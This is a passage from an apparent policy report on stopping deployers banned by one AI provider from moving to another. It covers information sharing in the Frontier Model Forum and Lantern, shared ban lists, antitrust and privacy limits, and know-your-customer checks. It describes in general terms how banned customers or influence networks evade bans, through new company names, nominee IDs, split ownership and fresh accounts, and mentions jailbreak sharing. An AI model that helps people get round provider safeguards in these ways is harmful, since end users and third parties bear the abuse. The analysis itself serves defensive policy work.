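American politicians have argued for more than a decade about banks refusing to serve lawful businesses, a practice critics call debanking. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that served merchants it suspected of fraud. Critics said the investigation also frightened banks into dropping lawful businesses, particularly payday lenders. The department ended it in 2017.

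On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It opposes denying customers financial services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavours their lawful business for political reasons. The order required bank regulators to remove from their guidance the concept of "reputation risk", which let examiners criticise a bank because a customer might bring it bad publicity. It also required regulators to look for banks that had unlawfully refused customers and take action against them, including fines where appropriate.

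In October 2025 two of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a rule to stop their staff from penalising banks over reputation risk or pressing them to close accounts because of customers' views or lawful business. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries or subjected them to extra review between 2020 and 2023. Its examples included firearms, oil and gas, and adult entertainment.

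These measures don't guarantee Civitai or itch.io a card account. They concern banks and their regulators, whereas Mastercard's brand rules bind acquirers by contract. An acquirer can also give commercial reasons for a refusal, such as a high risk of chargebacks or lawsuits, and it would be difficult to distinguish these reasons from political ones.

The case for fair-access rules is strong where so few networks exist. A lawful shop that none of them will serve may have to close, and its owner can't vote the networks out or, in most cases, appeal to a court. But acquirers bear part of the loss when a merchant fails, so forcing them to accept everyone would leave them paying for other people's risks. Their freedom to refuse also helped get non-consensual images of real people removed from Civitai. Listing a merchant for exceeding a published chargeback threshold is easier to defend than dropping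 one for damaging a brand, because the merchant can check the figures and dispute them.

### What model providers lack

MATCH works across competing acquirers because they all must follow Mastercard's rules. Model providers don't belong to a similar network that could require them to record banned customers. A comparable list for AI companies would therefore cover only those that chose to join, unless a law required them all to take part.

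Acquirers can also face a financial penalty for skipping a check, and they may have to cover a bad merchant's chargebacks. A model provider that accepts a rival's banned customer earns revenue from it, while most of the harm may fall on end users or third parties. The provider risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, but it faces no fixed charge for failing to ask about the customer's past.

The list would be much less useful if owners' identities weren't verified. Maria Lee's new company had a different name and website, but her Social Security number identified her. Most of the model providers that PIRG tested asked new developers for little more than an email address and a card number. A list based on those details would catch careless customers but miss anyone who used a new email address and another card. Know-your-customer rules could give providers better information.

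Mastercard acquirers also share definitions, such as what counts as an excessive chargeback rate. AI companies' usage policies differ, so a political campaign tool can break OpenAI's policy and comply with Anthropic's. An AI company that found such a tool on a shared list would need to know what the tool had done to get banned.

Card networks can, however, put pressure on AI applications that no model provider can reach. Civitai ran open-weight models, so the models' developers couldn't cut it off, but it still changed its rules to get card payments back. That pressure works only on applications that sell something to the public, so it has little effect on a free application or on a propaganda group that uses a chatbot to write posts.

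## Sharing information between AI companies: the Frontier Model Forum agreement and proposals to go further

Model providers have no counterpart to Mastercard that can compel them to share information about banned customers, so sharing is voluntary. The main agreement so far is between six American companies, which wrote it with biological weapons and advanced hacking in mind. It is unclear whether it covers banned deployers.

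### What the Forum's members agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share information about safety risks with other companies and with governments. Nobody created a way to check whether they did, a flaw that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

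On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The last column of the table below gives the most natural reading of how each applies to a banned deployer.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Could it include a banned deployer? |
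|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), tampering with training data | The technique, but not the deployer's name |
| Threats, meaning unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them | Possible threat actors, methods of attack, technical traces of an attack | Perhaps, if the deployer used false accounts or attacked the model |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own | No |

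Only Forum members take part, and they exchange material in confidence through legal and technical systems the Forum built. The Forum says these systems protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A company that receives information may use it only for listed purposes, such as testing models, fixing security gaps and "threat actor profiling". The Forum had also tried out a simpler service that alerted people doing similar work at the other companies when Anthropic published research on jailbreaks and when OpenAI published its threat reports.

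In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* described the first year's results as promising and said they included "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items exchanged or an example of a company closing an account because of another member's warning.

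The documents also don't mention sharing the names of banned deployers. A hacking group that breaks into accounts would probably count as a threat actor. FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, would be hard to fit into any category, because it had an ordinary account and its fault was giving children unsafe answers. The list of permitted uses includes improving systems that detect misuse but doesn't mention turning away a customer.

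The narrow scope was deliberate. The Forum argues that vague sharing schemes send their members too many irrelevant reports, and the volume of bans supports its argument. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. A rival that received all those names would have little use for most of them. A workable scheme for deployers would have to leave out ordinary chatbot subscribers and report only the business accounts that a provider had closed for serious harm.

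### Cooperation against model copying

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect rivals distilling their models in breach of their terms. The Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on the subject issued that February.

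This cooperation comes closer to sharing information about banned customers than anything in the Forum's account of its first year. Copying on this scale depends on fraudulent accounts, and a provider that recognises one laboratory's methods can help another provider find that laboratory's accounts. The cooperation did not prevent the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which began later in April. It may have helped Anthropic detect that campaign, though the company has not said so.

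The three companies also had an unusually strong motive to cooperate, since each had been copied and stood to lose business to the laboratories responsible. When a toymaker endangers children, the harm falls on families, and a provider gains little by warning its rivals. The April cooperation shows that competing providers can share information about customers, but not that they would do so for the public's benefit.

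### Plans for wider exchanges

President Trump's AI Action Plan called in 2025 for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Several American industries already have such centres, through which companies warn one another about cyberattacks. In February 2026 an official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, described the AI-ISAC as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date for it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

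Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that the planned centre would serve industries that use AI but not the companies that develop it. They propose a centre whose members would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the main cloud companies and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would supply attacker profiles and urgent alerts, while the companies would supply incident reports, details of new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. They are concerned with sabotage of the models, so it is unclear whether their centre would handle deployers that break a usage policy.

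Other plans followed during 2026, mostly about software security:

- In July, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).
- The same month, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center".
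- In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

A planned standards body might matter more for banned customers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies are modelling it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records and can bar them from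 the industry, so a similar body could in principle keep a list of banned deployers, though the three companies have not announced any plan to do this.

### Three ways to warn the next provider

A provider can warn others about a customer by publishing a report, sending them technical details to search for, or adding the customer to a list that they check before accepting new customers. Each option gives other providers more to act on than the one before it, but also carries more legal risk. How well these options work depends on the customer, as the cases of a suspended toymaker and a covert influence network illustrate.

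**Published threat reports** need no agreement, and every provider can read them, including those outside the Forum. Mistral could have learned from PIRG's report on Kumma, FoloToy's toy bear, that a Mistral model had told testers how to light matches. It could then have looked for FoloToy among its customers, or bought a bear and tested it. But FoloToy made the news because a consumer group had tested its toy. If OpenAI had quietly suspended a less well-known toymaker, other providers would have had no published report to read.

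Threat reports are better suited to influence networks, which OpenAI and Anthropic regularly write about. OpenAI used details from one of Anthropic's reports to recognise A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. But a provider usually investigates and bans the accounts before it publishes, which gives the network time to move, and the network can then read the report to learn how it was detected.

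**Technical indicators** are details a computer can look for, such as an email domain, a server's network address or a link to a fake news site. Companies can exchange some of them as hashes, which are short codes calculated from the original. Two providers that hash the same email address in the same way get the same code, so they can find a shared customer without exchanging customer lists.

For a toymaker, the most useful indicators might be its server's address and a distinctive passage from its system prompt. The second provider would know from a match that a suspended toy was running on its model, even if the account belonged to a contractor or was in another company's name. The provider could then test the toy, which took PIRG about ten minutes with Kumma. A hash of the prompt would no longer match if the toymaker changed a single word, so providers would need a method that also finds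 close matches.

An influence network would try harder to avoid a match. It can register new email addresses and rent another server in an afternoon, but it cannot as easily replace the fake news sites it has spent months promoting, and its requests for articles are likely to include their names. A second provider that found those names could link several accounts and watch them before deciding whether to close them. A provider that bans a group often can no longer see what the group is doing, so sharing indicators can help another provider keep track of it.

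**A shared ban list** would resemble MATCH, the card industry's record of terminated merchants. An entry might contain the company's name, its owners, the date and a reason from an agreed set, such as "unsafe product for children". Providers would check the list before opening a business account. The second provider would learn about the toymaker before supplying it, and could refuse it or accept it only if it passed a test and used the provider's own filters. A company that sells toys under its own name and has registered owners would have difficulty avoiding the list.

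The most powerful of the three designs would barely affect an influence network, because the entry would contain whatever names the operators had invented for the old account, and they would invent others for the new one. The design therefore works best against businesses that operate openly, many of which could be persuaded to fix their product, and least well against covert groups. Stronger identity checks would narrow that gap, but until providers have them, technical indicators are more useful against a network that hides.

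### How much one service's reports help another

Even a well-run exchange may catch only a small part of the abuse. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) measured this inside Google by pooling two weeks of abuse reports from six of the company's services in April 2015. The reports covered email spam, fake account registrations, spam comments, fake engagement on YouTube, websites spreading malicious software, and failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The abuse came from 45 million internet addresses.

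For each pair of services, the researchers calculated how much of the abuse at service A came from addresses that service B had also reported:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

For example, about 43% of fake accounts came from an address that had also failed a CAPTCHA, the highest overlap for any pair of services. An average service could catch 14% of its abuse by using reports from the others.

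Blocking every reported address would also have shut out many legitimate users, because people in the same household, office or mobile network often share an address. About 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic. Depending on whose reports it used, Google's registration service could have turned away up to 16% of its legitimate new users, although some of those may have been abusers it had missed. When the researchers counted only addresses with a CAPTCHA failure rate above 90%, the 43% overlap fell to 10%.

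The reports also went out of date quickly. Two-thirds of the abusive addresses were active for only one day of the fortnight, partly because internet companies reassign addresses. The average device used 20 addresses in that time. Thomas and colleagues concluded that a service should feed shared reports into its own detection system instead of using them as a blocklist.

These results are a rough guide at best for model providers. A computer that sends spam may have no reason to visit YouTube, whereas a person banned from one chatbot has an obvious reason to try another, so the overlap between two providers could be much higher than 14%. A deployer's company name and bank details also last longer than a home internet address. On the other hand, all six services belonged to Google, which could combine their records without a competitor's cooperation or legal advice. Resellers and aggregators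 pose a problem similar to that of shared addresses, because blocking one of their accounts cuts off every customer behind it.

### Lantern, a working exchange for child safety

Technology companies already share information about people who sexually exploit children online. They do so through Lantern, a programme that an industry group called the Tech Coalition launched in 2023. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* lists 31 participants at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

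Participants in Lantern exchanged 983,602 "signals" in 2025. Almost all were web links or hashes of known images and videos, and 32,729 were keywords or prompts for generative AI. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, contained information about an account. Someone at the company sharing a signal must review it first. Lantern doesn't allow automatic bans, and the company that receives the signal must investigate for itself and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules.

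Sharing information can expose a banned user who has returned, as one case from the report shows. Meta shared details of a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images. The gaming platform Roblox used those details to find and act against alternate accounts linked to a user it had banned. In another case, a signal from Meta led the payment company Block to a network of 18 accounts suspected of buying or selling abuse material.

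Lantern's overall results are harder to judge. Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of its signals, not counting those the original company had already dealt with. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave a figure of 102,082 for the previous year, so the total fell by more than two-thirds while the number of participants grew. Reporting is voluntary, and the Tech Coalition attributes year-to-year changes partly to how companies use signals and record outcomes. But it also wants participants to share more account information and more recent events, which suggests that many signals arrived too late or contained too little information to produce a match.

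Lantern also has advantages that an exchange about AI deployers would lack. Its participants largely agree on what they are looking for, since child sexual abuse material is illegal in all but ten countries (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026, *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*), whereas AI companies' policies differ on much of what they prohibit. The same images also circulate for years, so one hash can find many copies. Companies use a similar database of 2.3 million hashes for terrorist material. A chatbot rarely gives the same harmful answer twice in the same words, so a hash of one answer would rarely match another.

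The most promising overlap is with "nudify" services, which use AI to produce fake nude images of real people. In 2025, social media companies shared 5,641 AI-related signals through Lantern, all of them web links, most commonly to these services. A model provider or cloud host could check those links against its own customers. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more AI companies in 2026. Providers may not need a new exchange for this kind of application, because Lantern already has rules and working software.

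### Antitrust law

In most cases, an American company may refuse a customer for its own reasons. An agreement between competitors to refuse the same customer, known as a joint refusal to deal or a group boycott, is much riskier. Courts condemn some outright and weigh the benefits of others against the harm to competition. Parler could not show that Amazon had an agreement with Twitter, but a deployer on a shared list would at least have evidence that the providers had communicated.

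The usual answer is for companies to exchange facts but make their decisions separately, as they do with MATCH and Lantern. This is a good defence only if the decisions are in fact separate. Many card acquirers refuse every merchant on MATCH, and if model providers treated their own list the same way, a court might see little difference between it and a boycott. The list would also have to exclude commercial disputes. An entry for Cursor, which OpenAI planned to drop because a competitor had bought it, would look like an attempt to shut out a rival.

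Companies have reason to be nervous about any coordination. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not banned customers, but it shows that people may sue over safety cooperation even when they can cite only public statements.

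For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could help a lot with ban lists, though the experts were not discussing those. Regulators could say which facts about a terminated customer providers may share, and confirm that each provider must decide for itself how to act on them.

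Banerjee and Aarne argue that existing exemptions for sharing cybersecurity information may not cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning a model's training data. They say the government should create a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies from liability for sharing information about such attacks. The main law on sharing cybersecurity information dates from 2015 and was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Neither that law nor the proposed safe harbour would do much for a provider reporting FoloToy, because a toy bear giving a child unsafe advice is not an attack on a computer system.

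### Privacy and defamation

Like MATCH, an AI ban list would need the owners' personal details as well as company names. In the European Union, providers would need a legal basis for sharing those details, and would usually have to let the owners see their entries and correct mistakes. Hashing reduces the exposure but doesn't make the data anonymous. There are at most ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so someone with the list could hash them all and see which hashes appear on it.

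The deployer's end users have a stronger claim to privacy than the deployer, since they have usually done nothing wrong. The best evidence against a companion chatbot or a talking toy may be private conversations, some of them with children. A provider can avoid sharing these conversations by sending a short description of the fault and the prompts that trigger it, so that the next provider can test the prompts itself.

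Government access is a further concern. According to a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR, Lantern's participants commit to accepting no contributions from governments and must disclose within 14 days any official attempt to gain access. Banerjee and Aarne would instead make government agencies full members of their centre. That may be reasonable for defending models against foreign spies, but it would be dangerous for a ban list. A government that tried to exclude Anthropic from federal work over a contract dispute could be tempted to add a deployer it disliked to the list.

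A listed company might also sue for defamation if the entry was false and damaged its business. American and English law give some protection to honest statements between parties with a shared interest in the subject, but a provider that acts with malice can lose that protection. An entry that says "Account suspended on 14 November for breaching the policy on minors" is much easier to defend than one that says "endangers children", because the provider has records to prove the first. Requiring a date, a specific rule and supporting evidence would protect the provider and help the next provider judge the case.

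### When a mistaken ban spreads

A deployer banned by mistake can currently switch to another provider, but a shared list could remove that option. As a hypothetical example, suppose a provider bans 1,000 deployers, 50 of them by mistake, and each then applies to four other providers. Without a shared list, if each provider independently rejects 10% of them, the probability that all four reject a given deployer is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Nearly all the deployers would find a new provider, including the 950 who deserved the ban.

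Now suppose that the four providers consult a list and each refuses 80% of those on it. The probability that all four refuse becomes

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

The list shuts out about 390 deployers that deserved it and about 20 that did not. If the providers investigated each case and refused only 20% of the 50 deployers listed by mistake, the probability that all four would refuse the same one would fall to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, and probably all 50 would find a supplier. A second review therefore matters far more than the list, but it costs more than rejecting a small customer, which costs almost nothing.

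Lantern requires such a review, but BSR warned that legal pressure to respond to every signal could lead companies to act on signals automatically. The same could happen to AI companies if courts began treating a listing as a warning and holding providers liable for ignoring it.

Errors are also harder to correct when nobody knows where an entry came from. Mastodon is a social network of thousands of independent servers. Their administrators can block other servers and often copy one another's blocklists. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) reports that even widely used lists often don't disclose which servers they draw on, and that one of them includes unpublished lists. An administrator who imports such a list can't tell whether several servers reached the same judgement independently or copied it from one another. Providers could prevent this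 by recording who made each entry, telling the deployer about it, and deleting it everywhere if the first provider reverses its ban.

BSR points out that openness also has risks, since publishing how an exchange works may help people evade it, expose its members to lawsuits and attract governments that want the data. But a deployer needs to know only what its own entry contains and how to challenge it, and providers can tell it that much without publishing their detection methods.

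### Providers outside the scheme

A list shared among the Forum's six members would not have kept FoloToy's bear offline, because its owners could already switch it to a model from Mistral, which is not a member. xAI is not a member either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's published safety framework 25% for information sharing, largely because most of its commitments are only things the company "may" do. The Forum says it intends to try sharing information with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies.

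However, three of the six (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) also run the three largest cloud businesses, which rent out the hardware that many deployers need for open-weight models. If their cloud divisions used the list, a banned deployer would have to find a smaller host as well as another model. That would make the list more effective, but it would also make a mistaken entry far more damaging.

Deployers that the list does exclude will tend to end up with the suppliers least interested in their past, and the displacement formula can be used to estimate how much this weakens the list. In the original example, the cut-off prevented about 12% of a year's harm. Suppose a ban list keeps the application offline for 30 days instead of seven, and 70% of its activity returns instead of 90%. If the new model is no more harmful than the old one, the cut-off prevents about 36%. If the new model is 30%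 more harmful per unit of activity, the cut-off prevents only about 16%, and if it is more than roughly 37% more harmful, the cut-off prevents less harm than it would without the list.

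## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing and for model access

A ban list is of little use if a banned customer can return with a new email address and another card. Banks deal with a similar problem through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to identify customers before doing business with them. In AI, cloud companies could check the people who rent their computers, and model providers could check the people who use their models. Most proposed laws concern the cloud companies, while some model providers have introduced checks of their own.

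### How KYC works in a bank

When a company opens a bank account, the bank asks for its name, address and registration details, and checks them against official records. The bank also has to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really own or control the company, because an owner can list a relative's name instead of their own. A common American definition covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it.

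The bank then judges how risky the customer is. A shop with a few local suppliers might face no further questions, while one that sends large sums to several countries would have to explain why. After opening the account, the bank watches for payments that don't fit the business and reports suspicious ones to the government.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts (known as structuring). Others hid behind shell companies. Compliance is also expensive. One estimate put the cost of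 fighting financial crime at $40.7 billion for American financial institutions in 2022.

### A proposal for the largest cloud customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks on anyone who rents enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. They wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them through the cloud. They also wanted the government to know who was building the most capable models.

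The checks would begin once a customer's rented chips had performed a threshold number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested the number used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could estimate a customer's total without looking at its code or data. They would warn the customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and stop supplying it if it reached the threshold without completing the checks.

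This design suits a market with a few very large customers. Anyone training a leading model needs thousands of connected chips and usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the cloud company already has some idea who they are. A customer could try structuring by dividing the work among several cloud companies so that each sees an amount below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud companies to share information and asked the government to explain how they could do so under antitrust law.

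Their paper deals with developing models and leaves aside the computing power needed to run them for users, which is what most deployers rent.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) says that foreign hackers who use American servers "can quickly move to replacement infrastructure" after an attack, so the proposal was partly a response to hopping between hosts. It drew on Donald Trump's January 2021 executive order about hackers and Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order about AI.

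The rule would cover American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, including American resellers but not foreign subsidiaries. Its definition of infrastructure includes filtering and delivery services like Cloudflare's. Providers would collect basic details from all customers to determine which were foreign, but would have to verify the identities of only the foreign ones.

| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce Department's proposed rule |
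|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | Those using about as much computing power as GPT-4's training, or more | Foreign customers of any size |
| Details of the customer | Registration, directors, address, tax number | Name, address, email, phone, means of payment, internet addresses |
| Details of the owners | Name, birth date, nationality, home address, ID number | The same details as for the customer |
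| Purpose | A general description | No general requirement |
| Reports to government | Customers who match a high-risk profile | Foreign customers training certain large models |

The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Each provider could choose how to verify customers, as long as its method gave it a reasonable belief about who they were. The provider would also have to decide when to refuse or close an account it couldn't verify, and how to help honest customers who failed the check. It would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.

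Foreign resellers would have to run equivalent checks. An American provider that found a reseller failing to do so would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers would also have a separate duty to identify to the department any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would set the technical definition of such a model later and update it as the technology changed. Breaking the rule could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

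### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted. That entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 also suggests the rule was not finalised, because the order was the basis for the duties on foreign resellers and large training runs.

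Members of Congress have also tried to impose similar duties by law, which they would have less reason to do if the rule were in force. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would order the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The companies would have to notify intelligence agencies and the cybersecurity agency CISA about customers linked to certain foreign entities. If the department found that a customer from one of those entities was using a cloud service for malicious cyber activity, it would have to ban that customer.

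Two other bills deal with foreign use of American chips. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which according to the law firm Latham & Watkins would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. In June, Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is much weaker than the identity checks in Gottheimer's earlier bill.

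### Why cloud rules would miss most banned applications

The Commerce Department's rule would have made little difference to the applications that model providers have cut off. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, is based in Utah, so its cloud company would have recorded its details without having to verify them. FoloToy, which sells a talking bear, is based in Singapore, so an American host would have had to verify its identity. But FoloToy's name was already public, and the host would not have had to ask what it sold.

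The rule also probably wouldn't apply to a model provider's API. It defines an infrastructure service as one on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined", as a deployer can on a rented server. A deployer using an API can only send requests to a model the provider has chosen.

Thresholds based on training are even further from the problem. Running a language model takes roughly two calculations per parameter for each token that it processes. Suppose a companion chatbot uses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and processes a billion tokens a day, or around 750 million words. It needs about

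$$2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

calculations a day. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ calculations, which this chatbot would take about 17,000 years to reach. Even the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would take it about 1,700 years. An application can therefore have a huge audience and still use a tiny amount of computing power by the standards of these rules.

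### What model providers check

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who want its most advanced models and certain features. Someone from the organisation submits a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. The check, as introduced, confirmed the person's identity but did not establish what the organisation was building.

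Anthropic began rolling out its own identity checks in 2026. *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to verify themselves when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, carries out the check, which usually takes under five minutes. The listed requirements don't include any information about the user's product.

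Anthropic also changed its privacy policy in July 2026 so it could ask for identity documents. A spokesperson said the change applied to a small number of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The help page describes a wider set of triggers, so Anthropic may be using the same check for several purposes.

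Model providers set extra conditions on access to sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets people who do defensive security work verify their identity to use capabilities that are restricted for others. Ansari reports that Google's cloud service requires customers to accept additional safety terms before using some of Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. These programmes are meant to keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. They do not affect toymakers or companion apps, which can use ordinary models.

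The usage tiers that most developers encounter do not depend on a customer's identity. OpenAI raises a customer's limits as its total payments reach $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, so a scammer with a working card can move up as easily as a legitimate customer.

| Check | What triggers it | What the customer provides | Does it ask about the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | A request for certain advanced models or features | One person's government ID | No |
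| Anthropic's identity verification | Certain capabilities, integrity checks, flagged accounts | A physical ID and sometimes a selfie | No |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | A request for restricted security capabilities | Proof of identity, or an application from an employer | Only whether the work is defensive |
| OpenAI's usage tiers | Higher spending | Payment | No |

Anthropic asks new developers what they plan to build, as PIRG's researchers found when they signed up as if to make a toy. The identity check is separate, so a customer can answer that question without proving who they are, and the check doesn't repeat the question. A bank would consider identity and intended use together, because it can't judge whether a payment is unusual without knowing what the business does.

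### How far these checks could go

Ansari's taxonomy of ways to oversee AI models in use includes "authenticated account identity", meaning that a provider records which account sent each request. All four companies in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already do this. Ansari therefore rates it as ready for use, but notes that it is not full KYC. A provider can trace a request to an account without knowing who really owns it.

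The taxonomy also rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, which differ in their resources and in whether they develop, deploy, fine-tune or use the model. Account identity is adequate against two of the twelve, partly effective against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six. No mechanism in the taxonomy is adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

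Ansari also explains why a scheme like Egan and Heim's would be hard to copy for API access. Customers who train models are few, large and committed to long jobs, whereas an API receives huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how KYC should operate under those conditions. A sensible version would check customers when they open an account or change their business, and use the traffic only to spot signs that their activity no longer matches what was checked.

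### Does any law require model providers to check deployers?

Neither the European Union nor the US government appears to require know-your-customer checks for model access. Ansari finds that the EU's AI Act, like Biden's revoked order, applies its computing threshold to training a model and doesn't address running one. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, but not to collect information about those companies. A voluntary EU code of practice for the most capable models mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. EU law is stricter for online marketplaces, which under the Digital Services Act must collect identity and registration details from traders before letting them sell to consumers.

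A related US House bill, introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report the models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). California has extended age checks to AI chatbots (McConvey, *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, 2026). An age check might keep a child away from a companion app, but it doesn't identify the app's operator to the model provider.

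### Four customers who might get past a check

#### A toymaker with a new company name

Suppose a provider suspends a toymaker, and the owner registers a new company and applies again. If she has to submit her own passport, the provider can recognise her, as long as it kept a record from her first application and compares the two. OpenAI's limit of one organisation per ID every 90 days would not stop her on its own, because she could wait.

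She could also ask an employee to submit an ID. A check on beneficial owners would then reveal her if she owned at least a quarter of the new company. If she and four partners each held 20%, none would reach that share, and the provider would have to find out who controlled the business. A federal register of company owners was supposed to make such checks easier from January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

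Even a perfect identity check would help only the provider that had suspended a developer. A rival would confirm her identity and accept her, unless the two companies shared a ban list. It would be more useful for the rival to ask what she was building. If she answered that she was making a talking bear for four-year-olds, the rival could test the bear before it went on sale. If she lied, the rival could close her account as soon as anyone noticed the toy in a shop, without arguing about whether its answers were harmful.

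Know-your-customer rules are probably most effective against a customer such as a toymaker. The business needs a bank account, a warehouse and a brand, so its owner can't change identities every week.

#### An app whose users bring their own keys

For a site like JanitorAI, the provider would check thousands of individual users but not the app's owner, who hasn't applied for access. Nearly all of the users would pass because they are who they claim to be.

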